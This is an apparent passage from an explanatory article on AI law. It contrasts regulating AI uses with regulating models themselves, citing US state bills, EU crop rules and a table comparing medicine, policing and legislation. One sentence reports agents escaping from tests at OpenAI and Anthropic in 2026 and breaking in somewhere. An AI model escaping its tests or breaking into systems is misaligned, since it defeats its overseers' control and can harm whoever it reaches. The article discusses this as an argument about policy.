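American state bills often use one definition to cover both task-specific and general-purpose systems. Wang and colleagues cite New Mexico's 2025 House Bill 60, which defines AI to include technology that generates content, decisions or predictions. The bill calls for information on where a system's data came from or who owns it, and on which factors in that data led to its outputs. A lender can explain that a loan score was based on data from its past applications, and that the factors were income, debts and missed payments. The developer of a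 language model would have to account for billions of documents, and no short list of factors explains why the model wrote a particular sentence. The developer could publish an enormous list of websites, but an applicant rejected by the model would learn almost nothing from it.

A New York bill, A6453-B, has the reverse mismatch. It defines AI in terms of predictions, recommendations and decisions, but includes provisions against theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Wang and colleagues think these provisions are clearly aimed at generative systems. This mismatch seems less harmful, because guarding weights makes sense for any valuable model, whereas New Mexico's question has no useful answer.

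Wang and colleagues recommend that lawmakers generally regulate how people use AI and what results from it. A ban on discriminatory lending works the same way whether a loan officer, a scoring program or a language model makes the decision. Rules for the model itself tend to rely on things that are easy to measure, such as the computing power used in training. A computing threshold can miss a misinformation bot trained with little computing power and cover a harmless climate model.

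Companies can also design around technical rules. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

The main objection is that some dangers arise before anyone has chosen a use for a model. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 had no customers and no intended purpose. A law about uses would have given nobody a duty to prevent the break-ins, although a law about consequences could punish them afterwards.

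Wang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They would allow rules on the technology itself if rules on use are impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare this to nuclear safety, where waiting for the damage is unacceptable. But they criticise California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. They object that such an assessment leaves out how people will use the model. That is true, but if lawmakers are to prevent a catastrophe, somebody has to judge the model before its uses are clear. An incomplete assessment is then better than none, as long as nobody treats it as proof of safety.

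Some rules can avoid the choice between regulating a model and regulating its use. Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and a laboratory as well as information. Suppliers can screen orders for dangerous biological material whichever model gave the advice, just as a payment cap applies whichever model runs the refund agent. Such rules work only if causing the harm requires passing a checkpoint like these. Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find routes that use uncontrolled materials, and an agent that attacks computers doesn't need a laboratory.

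### Who keeps the product within its boundary?

| | What the rules regulate | What sets the boundary | What a person must do | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicine | The finished product | The maker's intended use | Set the treatment plan, or review the basis of a recommendation | The FDA cleared UpDoc; general chatbots can stay outside |
| UK policing | A force's use of AI | Often, how high the stakes seem | Evaluate beforehand and review outputs | The government is promoting adoption; critics want a pause |
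| US state bills | AI systems or models | A legal definition | Disclose data or assess the model, depending on the bill | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |

In most of these cases, the boundary is a description that the person typing a request may never have read. UpDoc is the exception because its software enforces the description, so the dose comes from the doctor's rule whatever the patient says. UpDoc also has the most precise human duty, since a doctor has to enter a maximum dose, while a police officer has to "review" several pages of prose. The drawback is that UpDoc uses very little of what a language model can do, and a patient with a wider question about their health will probably take it to a general chatbot.
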